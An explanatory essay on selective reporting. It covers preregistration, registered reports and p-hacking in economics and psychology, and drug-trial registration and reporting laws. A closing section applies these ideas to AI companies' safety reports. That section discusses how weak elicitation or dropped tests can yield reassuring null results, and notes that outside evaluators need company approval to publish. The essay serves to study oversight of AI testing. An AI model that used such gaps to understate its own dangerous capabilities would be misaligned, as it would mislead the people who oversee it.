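Brodeur and colleagues first looked at results within half a standard error of the .05 threshold. Results from preregistered experiments were 1.8 percentage points less likely to be on the significant side, with a 95% interval from about 7 points less likely to 3.5 points more likely. The working paper reports well over 95% power to detect a difference of 2.5 points, but the standard error of 2.7 points implies power of only about 15%. The comparison therefore makes a large effect of registration unlikely but doesn't rule out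 a modest one.

They also fitted a selection model to each group:

| Experiments | How many times as likely a significant result is to appear as a null one |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| All preregistered | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without a complete plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with a complete plan | 1.38 |

Preregistered experiments with a complete plan also did better on the caliper test. Their results near the significance threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant than those of preregistered experiments without one, and four of the five versions of this estimate were statistically significant.

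Researchers choose whether to write a plan, however, and the estimates hint that this choice matters. Experiments registered without a plan look worse than unregistered ones, and preregistered experiments as a whole look no better than unregistered ones. If plans reduced selective reporting and registration alone did nothing, experiments registered without a plan should resemble unregistered ones, and preregistered experiments as a whole should look better. The estimates would fit this pattern if careful researchers attached plans, less careful ones registered without them, and nobody changed how they worked.

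Experiments whose registrations discussed statistical power also had a lower ratio, 1.38 compared with 1.77 for the others. Discussing sample size doesn't restrict what a researcher does with the data afterwards, yet the difference was more than half as large as the one associated with a full plan. Both practices may simply be more common among researchers who prepare their studies well. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned the analysis of power discussions in advance, and they report all these ratios without standard errors, so some of the differences may be noise.

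The estimates are also consistent with a real effect of plans. Preregistration was 25 percentage points more common in the five most prestigious journals, where the pressure to find significant results may be greater. If preregistered experiments start out with more selection, plans could be reducing it to the level elsewhere. The caliper test controlled for the journal and for author characteristics such as where they trained, but none of the controls measures how honest or well organised a researcher is.

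Pre-analysis plans take time to write, especially in economics, where an experiment often has several hypotheses and many outcomes. This probably burdens junior researchers and those without assistants most. Seniority and university ranking did not clearly predict who preregistered, but single authors preregistered less often than teams.

Economics experiments may also have had little selection to remove. An earlier study applied the same method to papers that used instrumental variables, a technique for estimating causal effects without an experiment, and found that significant results were 4.72 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Results from the 2018–2021 experiments were also distributed much like those from 2005–2011. Since there is little sign of a decline in this literature, registration is unlikely to have caused one.

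### Accepting articles before the results exist

Registered reports go further than a registered plan because the journal commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 registered reports that psychology journals had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

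Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the interval around the 44% runs from about 32% to 56%. If both groups had tested equally promising hypotheses with equal power, the registered reports would show how often psychologists' main hypotheses succeed when nobody selects the results. By the earlier conversion formula, a null result would then have been about 3% as likely as a positive one to appear in the ordinary literature.

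Registered reports probably tested less promising hypotheses than other papers did. Many of the early ones were replications, and researchers often choose the format to test a finding they doubt. They may also choose it when they expect a null result and want a guarantee that a journal will publish it. Both habits would lower the share of positive results even if reporting didn't change.

But better hypotheses can explain only part of the difference. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary articles was true, the studies would have needed 96% power to support 96% of them. Schneck (2017) estimated average power in psychology at 68% for medium-sized effects. If all the hypotheses were true and power was 68%, a null result would still have been only about 9% as likely as a positive one to appear in print. Power would be higher if the true effects were larger, but 96% is hard to explain without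 heavy selection. Low power is also an unlikely reason for the null results in registered reports, because reviewers can ask for a larger sample before the study begins.

Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain the gap. Their comparison can't separate the effects of the format's parts. A registered report includes a detailed plan, expert criticism of the methods while they can still be changed, and a promise to publish. Any of these could account for some of the 52 points. A closer test would have all authors write the same kind of plan, then randomly offer some of them early acceptance.

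### A change of editorial policy without registration

In February 2015, the editors of eight health-economics journals announced that good studies had potential merit whether or not they rejected a null hypothesis. Their *Editorial Statement on Negative Findings*, which the American Society of Health Economists (ASHEcon) keeps online, encourages authors to submit such work. The editors also promised to remind referees of the policy when inviting them to review. Authors did not have to register anything or write a plan.

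Blanco-Perez and Brodeur (2019), in *Publication Bias and Editorial Statement on Negative Findings*, tested whether the announcement changed what the journals published. They filed a plan for the study before collecting the data, then gathered test statistics from 230 articles in five of the eight journals. Before the announcement, 55% of the tests were significant at the .05 level. In papers submitted and published after it, 44% of the tests were.

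If economists kept running the same tests, this change made a null result about 1.6 times as likely to appear, relative to a significant one. But the fall might have happened anyway, so Blanco-Perez and Brodeur also followed the *Journal of Public Economics* and *Labour Economics*, which had made no such announcement. The share of significant results rose in those two journals. Subtracting the change there from the change in the health journals gave an estimated effect of about 18 percentage points.

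This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the share of significant results would have moved in parallel in the two groups of journals if the editors had said nothing. That share was fairly stable in both groups in the year before, which supports the assumption. Still, about a third of the 18-point estimate comes from the rise in the comparison journals. If something particular to those journals caused the rise, the simple drop of about 12 points is the better estimate.

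The sample has an important weakness that the large number of tests conceals. There were only five journals with the policy and two without it, and anything else that changed at a couple of them would affect the result. Omitting each of the health journals in turn left the estimate between 17 and 20 points, so no single one of them produced it. It would have been more reassuring to have more comparison journals, particularly since the plan had named only the *Journal of Public Economics*. (Using that journal alone did not change the main conclusions.)

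The change began surprisingly quickly. Among papers submitted before the announcement but published afterwards, only 43% of the tests were significant. Their authors could not have taken the policy into account, so editors and referees must have been responsible for much of the early change, either by accepting more null results or by treating them more kindly during revision. The share then fell to 36% among the most recent papers, submitted in 2017 or later, as would happen if authors slowly adjusted as well.

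Blanco-Perez and Brodeur could not tell whether more null results were published overall. Economists might have sent their null results to the health journals and their significant ones elsewhere, which would change where results appeared without making the literature more complete. To check, they collected health-economics working papers from 2014 to 2018 and found that the share of significant tests had fallen in those papers too. This makes it less likely that results only moved between journals, but the analysis had no comparison group and was not planned in advance.

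### How registration fails

The policy in health economics addressed researchers' expectation that journals would reject null results. Registration is meant to keep researchers from changing a study without anyone noticing, but they can still do much of this if the registry entry is vague, late or ignored.

The simplest problem with registration is vagueness. Suppose an economist registers a trial of a savings programme and writes that she will test whether it improves household welfare. She can measure income, spending, school attendance and life satisfaction, all of which fit that description, then report only the one that improved and truthfully state that she preregistered the study. A plan prevents p-hacking only if it specifies the outcome and also other choices, such as which participants to exclude and which statistical model to use. Ofosu and Posner examined 195 pre-analysis plans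 from 2011 to 2016 and argued that they were not comprehensive enough to achieve their purpose.

Researchers also register late. The American Economic Association's journals have required registration for field experiments since January 2018, but only 35% of the test statistics Brodeur and colleagues took from those journals came from experiments registered before the trial ended. Only 29 of their 314 articles reported experiments registered before the trial began. Registering halfway through a trial can still prevent outcome switching if the researcher has not seen the results, but readers cannot know whether she had.

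Even a clear and timely registry entry achieves little if nobody notices when the published paper departs from it. The COMPare project, led by the British doctor Ben Goldacre, checked 67 trials that appeared in five leading medical journals over about six weeks in 2015. It compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the protocol or registry entry. In 58 trials, the discrepancies were serious enough that the team wrote to the journal asking for a correction. The papers reported an average of more than five undeclared new outcomes each. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

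These journals had endorsed reporting standards that cover changes to outcomes, so the problem was enforcement. Referees may never check the registry, and a journal that has already published a trial has little reason to publicize a fault in it.

Some departures from the plan are reasonable. Participants may drop out in unexpected numbers, or a planned measure may not work, and following the plan regardless would produce a worse study. But when authors don't disclose the change, readers can't tell a sensible correction from a search for significance. In a 2016 study, Franco and colleagues compared questionnaires from the TESS archive with the resulting papers and found that about 40% of the studies did not report all their experimental conditions and about 70% did not report all their outcomes. Lack of space may explain some of these omissions, but someone reading only the paper could not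 have noticed them.

Finally, researchers may register a study and never share it. Ensinck and Lakens (2025) used an inception cohort to measure how many registered studies researchers made public. Bogdan, writing for the Association for Psychological Science, cites their work and counts unshared studies among the field's remaining problems. Outside medicine, researchers usually face no penalty for abandoning a registered study. Legal duties to report results apply mainly to the sponsors of drug trials.

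### When less p-hacking leaves more bias

Even a plan that works perfectly may not make the average published effect more accurate. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, analyse a mathematical model in which journals favour significant results and researchers respond to that preference. They distinguish two kinds of p-hacking. Fast p-hacking changes the p-value a lot at each attempt, such as when a researcher discards a failed experiment and reruns it. Slow p-hacking changes it a little at a time, such as by dropping a few outliers or moving the boundary between two age groups.

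In the model, a researcher starts with an honest estimate. She can draw new estimates, each taking more effort than the last, and she can adjust the estimate she has, which takes more effort the larger the adjustment. The journal always publishes significant results but is less likely to publish null ones. The researcher therefore p-hacks only when the better chance of publication is worth the effort, and she adjusts an estimate only if it is already close to the significance threshold.

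Slow p-hacking has two opposing effects on the average published estimate. It raises the average by turning null results into significant ones, which journals publish more readily. But the adjusted results land just past the significance threshold, so they are the smallest of the significant results and lower that group's average.

A simplified example shows how the balance depends on the journal. The true effect is 0.10 and every study has a standard error of 0.10, so an estimate must be at least about 0.196 to be significant. Slow p-hackers adjust any estimate between 0.150 and 0.196 until it just reaches the threshold. Fast p-hackers repeat a study once if the first result isn't significant, and report the second result either way.

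| Average published effect (true effect 0.10) | Journals publish no null results | Null results are half as likely to appear |
|---|---|---|
| No p-hacking | 0.249 | 0.122 |
| Slow p-hacking | 0.225 | 0.132 |
| Fast p-hacking | 0.249 | 0.154 |

Slow p-hacking makes the average published estimate more accurate if journals publish no null results, because it adds modest estimates to a literature that otherwise contains only large ones, but less accurate if journals publish half of the null results. Fast p-hacking never makes the average more accurate. If journals publish no null results, it leaves the average unchanged, because a second lucky result is no more inflated than a first. Otherwise, it replaces null results that journals might have published.

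Cai and colleagues prove the general version of this pattern. In their model, banning fast p-hacking never increases the bias, and reduces it whenever researchers would otherwise have p-hacked this way. Banning slow p-hacking increases the bias if journals are selective enough. This is a problem for pre-analysis plans, which mainly prevent slow p-hacking. A researcher with a strict plan can still discard an experiment with a null result and repeat it exactly, which is Cai and colleagues' leading example of fast p-hacking.

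They applied a version of the model to two literatures. The first concerns nudges, changes in how a choice is presented that are meant to steer people towards a better option. Across 328 published studies, the average effect was 0.53 standard deviations. The model estimated that the true average was 0.17, and that the published average would have been 0.96 if journals had selected results in the same way but nobody had p-hacked. By this estimate, p-hacking removed 54% of the bias. Many results in this literature sit just above the significance threshold, as they would if researchers had engaged in slow p-hacking.

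In the second literature, on whether development aid increases economic growth, the model estimated that p-hacking had the opposite effect, increasing the bias by 27%. The average published correlation was 0.185. The model estimated that it would have been 0.121 without p-hacking and that the true average was −0.113. Results in this literature don't bunch at the threshold. Other economists have accused its researchers of trying different control variables until aid appears to work, and each new set of controls could change an estimate a great deal.

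These figures are illustrations more than measurements. The published averages use the most significant estimate from each nudge study or aid paper, and the averages without p-hacking are hypothetical. The standard error on the 0.96 for nudges is 0.18. The model also assumes that true effects follow a bell curve and that fast p-hackers try at most once more, though Cai and colleagues report that allowing more attempts made little difference.

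They don't recommend p-hacking. Their result concerns the average size of published effects, and slow p-hacking still adds false positives and makes individual papers less trustworthy. The result does mean that binding plans work best when journals are also willing to publish null results. If a very selective field adopts binding plans without that willingness, honest researchers will produce more null results, journals will reject them, and the significant results that remain will be more exaggerated on average. But the model keeps journals' preferences fixed, and the health-economics editors showed that those can change.

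### Which changes have the best evidence

The evidence that registration reduces selective reporting is strongest for registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known. The comparison with ordinary articles is observational, but differences in hypotheses cannot easily explain the 52-point gap. Early acceptance also removes the author's main reason to improve the p-value. Registered reports must still have had little effect on psychology as a whole, because journals had published so few of them by 2018.

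Editorial policy comes next. The health-economics study has the best design of those discussed here because it followed similar journals over the same years, and the policy required almost no resources. Editorial policy ranks lower because the evidence comes from a single announcement, which may partly have moved null results from one journal to another. The TESS survey experiments give this explanation some indirect support, because authors often withheld null results that they expected journals to reject, and an editor's announcement can change that expectation.

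There is moderate evidence that binding pre-analysis plans reduce selective reporting. Results near the significance threshold showed fewer signs of it in experiments with such plans, but careful researchers may be more likely to write plans. The experiments also all came from one set of leading economics journals, and even those without plans showed little selective reporting.

Larger samples probably explain more of the improvement in psychology's p-values than any other change. They would rank first among the causes of less distortion, but they rank below plans as a cause of less selective reporting, because the evidence from psychology does not show whether well-powered null results are more likely to be published.

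The evidence is weakest for registration alone. It made no clear difference in economics, and the heart trials changed in too many other ways to isolate its effect. Registration may help mainly indirectly, by letting others detect selective reporting. COMPare could identify switched outcomes only because the investigators had publicly recorded what they planned to measure.

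## What happened when drug companies had to register their trials

Drug companies have more at stake than academics, because a failed trial may mean losing a product rather than a publication. The company usually paid for the trial, so it also decides what happens to the results. If norms against selective reporting only work on people with little at stake, we would expect them to have failed with drug companies.

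Drug trials are the best-documented case of selective reporting. Regulators hold records of trials that companies never published, so researchers can count the missing trials rather than infer them from the published results.

### From withheld trials to legal duties

The rules followed several scandals over withheld results. In the early 2000s, it emerged that SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, had concealed evidence that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased their suicidal thoughts, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, a 2026 Undark article republished by The Good Men Project. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later ordered its strongest warning for certain antidepressants. ProMarket reports that Merck hid evidence that its painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

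In 2004, a committee of medical journal editors announced a rule requiring investigators to register any trial starting on or after 1 July 2005 before enrolling patients. Before enrolling patients, a company doesn't know whether it will want to publish the results, so it has to register every trial it might want to publish, including those that later fail. The only penalty for not registering is rejection by the journal, which depends on editors checking. Leading anesthesiology journals were still publishing many unregistered trials in 2013.

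A US law, the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, required many trials to be registered and added a requirement to report results. The sponsor, meaning the company, university or other body that initiates the trial, is usually responsible for complying. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists studies the law doesn't cover, including observational studies, studies of behavioural treatments and the earliest phase of drug trials. By one estimate, the law covers slightly less than a quarter of all clinical trials. A rule that took effect in January 2017 clarified the law and required sponsors to submit more data.

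The European Commission introduced a similar duty to report results, and sponsors had to comply by 21 December 2016 (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018, *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*).

| Rule | What sponsors or investigators must do | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical editors' rule (2005) | Register before enrolling patients | Journals | Refusal to publish |
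| US law (2007) and reporting rule (2017) | Register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient; post summary results within a year of completing the main data collection | FDA | Fines of $10,000 a day |
| European Commission requirement | Post results within a year of the trial's completion | European and national regulators | Varies by country |

### Antidepressant trials in the FDA's files

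The FDA's files can serve as an inception cohort. To get a drug approved, a company must report the results of all its Phase II and Phase III trials, the middle and late stages of testing in patients. The FDA also receives each trial's plan before it begins, so the company can't later hide the trial or switch its primary outcome without the agency noticing. FDA reviewers judge whether each trial succeeded, and outsiders can read their reviews of approved drugs.

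In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these reviews to list 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, then searched for the matching articles. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) did the same for four newer drugs. They called a trial transparently reported if a journal article agreed with the FDA about whether the drug had worked. Below, "negative" means any trial the FDA did not consider clearly positive.

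| | 12 older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | 4 newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Positive trials | 37 | 15 |
| Positive trials transparently reported | 36 | 15 |
| Negative trials | 37 | 15 |
| Negative trials transparently reported | 4 (11%) | 7 (47%) |
| Trials with no published results | 23 | 6 |
| Trials published with a misleading conclusion | 11 | 2 |
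| Average effect in FDA files (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in journals (standard deviations) | 0.41 | 0.29 |

More than nine in ten published trials of the older drugs appeared positive, although the FDA had judged only half of all the trials positive. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the share of trials whose results companies did not publish ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion.

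The odds that companies reported a negative trial transparently were 6.6 times as high for the newer drugs as for the older ones (95% interval 1.6 to 26.4). Journals overstated the average effect of the older drugs by about a third and that of the newer drugs by about a fifth.

Rising statistical power doesn't easily explain this result, because the share of positive trials was the same in both periods and the comparison tracks negative trials directly. Larger samples could still have made null results harder to dismiss, since the median trial had about 440 patients in the newer group and 148 in the older one.

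The odds ratio also treats the trials as independent, but the 15 negative trials cover only four drugs, and a company usually has one publication strategy for each drug. The companies transparently reported all four negative trials of vortioxetine and the one negative trial of levomilnacipran, compared with two of five for desvenlafaxine and none of five for vilazodone. Without vortioxetine, the newer figure would be 3 of 11, or 27%. That is still better than 11%, but it would be weak evidence of a general change.

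Turner and colleagues also list the trials' registry numbers, which allows a rough check on whether registration mattered. Eight of the 15 negative trials have a number, and companies reported six of those eight transparently. Of the seven without a number, companies reported one transparently, and the other six were the only trials that never appeared in a journal.

If registration made concealment harder, fewer registered trials would go missing. But five of the seven unregistered trials tested vilazodone, so the difference between registered and unregistered trials may mostly reflect what happened with one drug. The unregistered trials may also have been run earlier, before companies had much reason to register.

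Registration did not prevent the misleading publication of the two desvenlafaxine trials. Both had registry numbers, and the FDA considered both negative. Journals published them only as a single pooled analysis, which departed from the original plan in how it handled patients who dropped out, and which found a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two results the FDA had reported, the benefit was not significant (p = 0.27). The article included the separate null results, but not until the fifth page of its results section.

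The reporting of trials for other drugs changed in the same direction. *Reporting bias in clinical trials*, a 2022 commentary, describes a study of heart and diabetes drugs approved between 2005 and 2014. Among published trials, 78 of 93 (84%) were reported transparently before the 2007 law and 74 of 76 (97%) afterwards. These figures leave out unpublished trials, and Turner and colleagues note that the study covered only "pivotal" trials, a label that companies and regulators often apply after a trial has succeeded.

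### The same drug with different funders

The FDA's files show what companies did with their own trials. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funding. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

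Her main analysis covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For each pair of treatments, she calculated how much better a drug did when its manufacturer was involved. In trials of paroxetine involving its manufacturer, 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31% on a placebo. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%. Paroxetine's advantage was therefore 16 percentage points when its manufacturer was involved and 2 points when it wasn't, a difference of 14 points.

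Across all the pairs, the manufacturer's involvement made a drug appear 0.17 standard deviations more effective, about half the average advantage of 0.35 over the comparison treatment. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to produce a significant result. The average likelihood was 24%.

A company could produce this pattern by designing trials that favour its drug or by publishing only the favourable ones. Oostrom found little evidence that trial design was responsible. Differences in dose, trial length, patients' age and other recorded features explained about 4% of the sponsorship effect, although the interval around that estimate ran from −38% to 45%. She could not measure some aspects of design, such as how closely doctors monitored patients.

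Selective publication seems to explain much more. Adding the 77 unpublished trials she could find reduced the sponsorship effect by about 20%. Many others were probably missing. She counted 163 comparable antidepressant trials that sponsors had registered between 2006 and 2010, but her data included results for only 23% of them. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones she had, selective publication would explain 50% to 90% of the effect, depending on how many were missing. She calls this a rough calculation that needs strong assumptions.

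The sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after the editors' 2005 rule than before it. It shrank gradually, as a growing share of published trials were registered. Oostrom also found a smaller effect in registered trials than in unregistered ones, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. She concludes that registration may be effective, but acknowledges that its effect is hard to separate from those of the reporting law and changing attitudes.

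The role of registration is more doubtful than the sponsorship effect itself. Only 12% of the sample was registered, and the registered trials appeared about ten years later on average, so comparing registered with unregistered trials is largely the same as comparing later with earlier years. Newer drugs have also had few trials with other funding, so the later estimates probably depend heavily on older drugs. The sponsorship effect could have shrunk because a drug's original manufacturer has less to gain from a flattering trial once the drug faces cheap generic competition.

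Oostrom's results also extend the evidence beyond that of Turner and colleagues, who covered only the trials that companies submitted to get a drug approved. About 86% of her sample was published after the drug had gone on sale, when companies run trials partly to produce marketing material.

### Who obeys the reporting law

Registration makes a trial's existence public, and the reporting law is meant to make its results public too. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 1,722 of them (41%) by the one-year deadline, and for 64% once late reports were included. The researchers described compliance as "poor, and not improving" and thought weak enforcement was the likely reason.

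Companies met the reporting deadline more often than universities, hospitals and governments, even though they have more money at stake in the results. Trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to meet it. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found a similar gap for one class of diabetes drugs. Results had been posted for 46% of the trials with industry funding, compared with 11% of those without it.

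Many universities were not set up to comply. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* cites a survey published in 2018 in which only 35% of academic organisations had a policy on reporting results. Researchers also change jobs, lose interest or decide that a small failed trial isn't worth the trouble. A university's missing results are therefore less likely than a company's to have been withheld to protect a product. They still distort the evidence if researchers neglect null results more readily than positive ones.

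Companies can comply better and still report with bias. A company can post a failed trial on the registry but publish a misleading article about it. It can also comply in most cases but withhold the few results that would hurt sales. An overall compliance rate can't reveal such bias, because it doesn't compare favourable and unfavourable results.

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, in *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, examined the primary outcomes that Phase II and Phase III drug trials reported to the registry and found no bunching just above the significance threshold. This is encouraging because it counts against one common form of p-hacking, but the analysis covers only reported results.

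In the newest audit, the FDA (2026) reported in a press release that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The release gives no separate figures for companies and universities.

The share of trials without results was lower in the FDA's analysis (29.6%) than in the 2020 audit (about 36%), but the difference may not reflect better reporting. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined. If its analysis included more old trials, their sponsors had longer to post results late, which could lower the share even if punctuality had not improved. Jennifer Miller, who ranks drug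 companies on transparency, told Undark that her work suggests transparency may be getting worse.

European sponsors have a similar record. Goldacre and colleagues audited 7,274 trials on the EU register and found that many had not reported their results. A more recent analysis by Till Bruckner, not yet peer reviewed, found that about half of European trials missed their deadline. GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency has begun to enforce the rules, but it is too early to know the effect.

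### Fines that nobody has paid

Before the FDA can fine a sponsor, it must send a private warning, called a pre-notice, and then a formal notice of noncompliance. The sponsor may face a fine if it does not correct the problem within 30 days. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026 and eight formal notices since 2021.

In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties named the eight recipients: five companies, a foundation and two individual doctors. It recorded no fines against them. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

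At $10,000 a day, the fine for a sponsor that was a year late would be $3.65 million, about a tenth of the $35 million that Oostrom gives as the average cost of a late-stage trial. Researchers at Oxford who track compliance estimate that the FDA could have collected more than $120 billion. A year's fine might not deter a company from hiding a result that threatened a very profitable drug, but it would be a serious cost for a hospital or a small firm.

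The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored a formal notice. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to make its pre-notices public but would not commit to fines, citing its discretion. MedPath's *FDA Increases Scrutiny on Clinical Trial Data Reporting* notes that a Supreme Court decision, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, may also limit the FDA's ability to impose fines through its own proceedings.

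### Which features of the system mattered

The FDA's possession of the full results can't by itself explain why companies later reported antidepressant trials more faithfully, because the agency had those results in both periods. It also required approval before sale in both periods. Companies gave the FDA the results of all 37 negative trials of the older drugs but reported only four of those trials transparently in journals. With both requirements in place, the regulator had an accurate picture of the drugs while doctors still read a misleading one. This is the firmest inference from the antidepressant studies, because it doesn't depend on why reporting later improved.

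The FDA's data may have influenced companies more once outsiders used them. Before 2008, a company could reasonably expect nobody to compare its articles with the agency's reviews. The first antidepressant study then published that comparison in a leading medical journal, and lawsuits and public rankings of companies added to the pressure. Turner and colleagues think the new policies probably played a major role, but allow that much of the improvement might have happened anyway. No study has separated the effect of this publicity from that of the policies.

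A public list of trials probably helped as well, but the evidence is weaker. It consists mainly of the smaller sponsorship effect after 2005 and the 15 negative trials of newer antidepressants, both of which have other plausible explanations. A register also has to be complete. The FDA's files included vilazodone trials with no registry number, which a researcher relying on the registry alone would not have known to look for. Even a complete list does not reveal results, as shown by the many registered antidepressant trials missing from Oostrom's data.

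Actual fines can't have caused any of the improvement, since the FDA has never imposed one. The legal duty might still have helped, because companies have lawyers and need the FDA's goodwill for their next drug. Among completed trials of the diabetes drugs, sponsors posted results for 110 of the 124 that the law covered (89%) and 177 of the other 687 (26%). But the two groups differ in many ways, including who ran the trials, so this is only weak evidence that the duty caused the gap.

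The FDA has never tried fines, so nobody knows how sponsors would respond to them. Nicholas DeVito, lead author on the 2020 audit, thinks that simply notifying sponsors might be enough to raise reporting considerably. Someone could test this by checking how many of the 3,000 trials covered by the March reminders gain results and comparing them with similar trials whose sponsors received no reminder.

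The FDA's strongest leverage over a company is its power to refuse approval, and that leverage probably weakens once the drug is on sale. The agency often approves a drug on condition that the company do further safety studies. KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* reports that hundreds of these studies were listed as delayed, some by more than a decade. In one, on the autoimmune drug Tavneos, the manufacturer had enrolled only 21 of a planned 300 patients about four years after approval.

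A more favourable analysis in *JAMA Network Open*, which RAPS's *Study* (2026) summarises, found that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and made most of the results public. Both findings could be correct, since companies can finish a study years late. Neither analysis compares a company's reporting before and after approval, so the claim that approval weakens the FDA's leverage over companies rests more on their incentives than on direct evidence.

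## How selection can enter AI companies' safety reports

The FDA's files let researchers count the drug trials that companies had left out of journals, but researchers have no comparable files for AI. Most of what they know about a new model's safety tests comes from its system card, in which the developer reports the model's capabilities, tests and risks. Some companies also write risk reports, which argue more broadly that the danger from their models is acceptable and may cover models that only their own staff use.

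An AI company can leave a result out of a safety report for many reasons, including haste, trade secrecy and the fear of helping criminals. It reports selectively only if the decision depends on what the result shows. Researchers could establish this for antidepressants from the regulator's files, but outsiders can usually establish only that something is missing from an AI company's report.

### Who runs the tests and who checks them

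A company's own staff normally choose the tests, run most of them and judge the results against the company's safety framework, a document that specifies which capabilities require stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this for its model Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe whether the model could help someone make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also gave the model long virology tasks and tested several snapshots from training, including versions that would not refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic then decided which of its own risk thresholds the model had reached.

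The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to June 2026. It found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were free to publish.

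Even a respected outside tester may need a company's approval to publish its findings. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed none of its conclusions at their request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had accepted the same approval requirement for its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

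### When finding nothing is good news

Psychologists usually hope for a significant result, but a company testing whether its model can help someone make a weapon usually hopes for a null result, much as a drug company hopes to find no side effects. A null result lets the AI company release the model with fewer safeguards.

A psychologist who runs a study with low statistical power will probably get a null result and may then be tempted to p-hack it. A company testing for a dangerous capability wants a null result, and a weak test will probably produce one without any manipulation. Such tests are often weak because of poor elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and number of attempts that testers use to draw out what a model can do. Poor elicitation can therefore give a company the result it wants, as p-hacking does for a psychologist. It need not be deliberate, since good elicitation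 takes time and skill, and both may be short before a launch.

The methods for detecting selection in journals work poorly on AI companies' safety reports. A caliper test needs a significance threshold, and the results in system cards usually have none. Safety frameworks contain thresholds, but companies often rely on judgement to decide whether a model has crossed one. For instance, Anthropic reported that it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had passed its threshold for help with known weapons, and decided that the model needed the stronger safeguards. Discovery rates are also hard to calculate, because companies often don't disclose how many tests they ran or how often they repeated them.

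Companies also have a reason to make their models look powerful. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's researchers reported that the company's Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. The model had written working exploits for them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The finding was alarming for safety, but it was also evidence to customers and investors that Anthropic had built something remarkable.

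*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, warns that the direction of reporting bias may depend on who is writing. Academics who attack a model's safeguards have more to gain from publishing the attacks that succeed. Developers may emphasise the defences they tested and leave out attacks that they never tried or that would be awkward to disclose. A reader who suspects selection in a system card therefore can't assume that the true danger is greater than the company reported. A high score on a test of coding skill, in particular, can help sell a model even when it is also a sign of danger.

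### Which tests to run

A human uplift trial is the most direct test of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Researchers compare how well participants perform with and without the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute examined. The institute's reviewers noted that xAI had no data on whether its model could carry out AI research, and that Meta had not tested its model for manipulation. One reviewer complained that companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and did not discuss how they chose which risks to examine.

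Some AI products have hardly any published safety tests. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The researchers judged 13 of the agents to have the highest levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four had disclosed any safety evaluation. An agent can use tools and keep a memory, so tests of the underlying model alone may miss some of its behaviour.

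A company's decision not to run a test could depend on earlier results. If it dropped a test because its previous model had done badly on it, it would be selecting based on results, even though it would have no new result to hide. Outsiders would see only a shorter list of tests.

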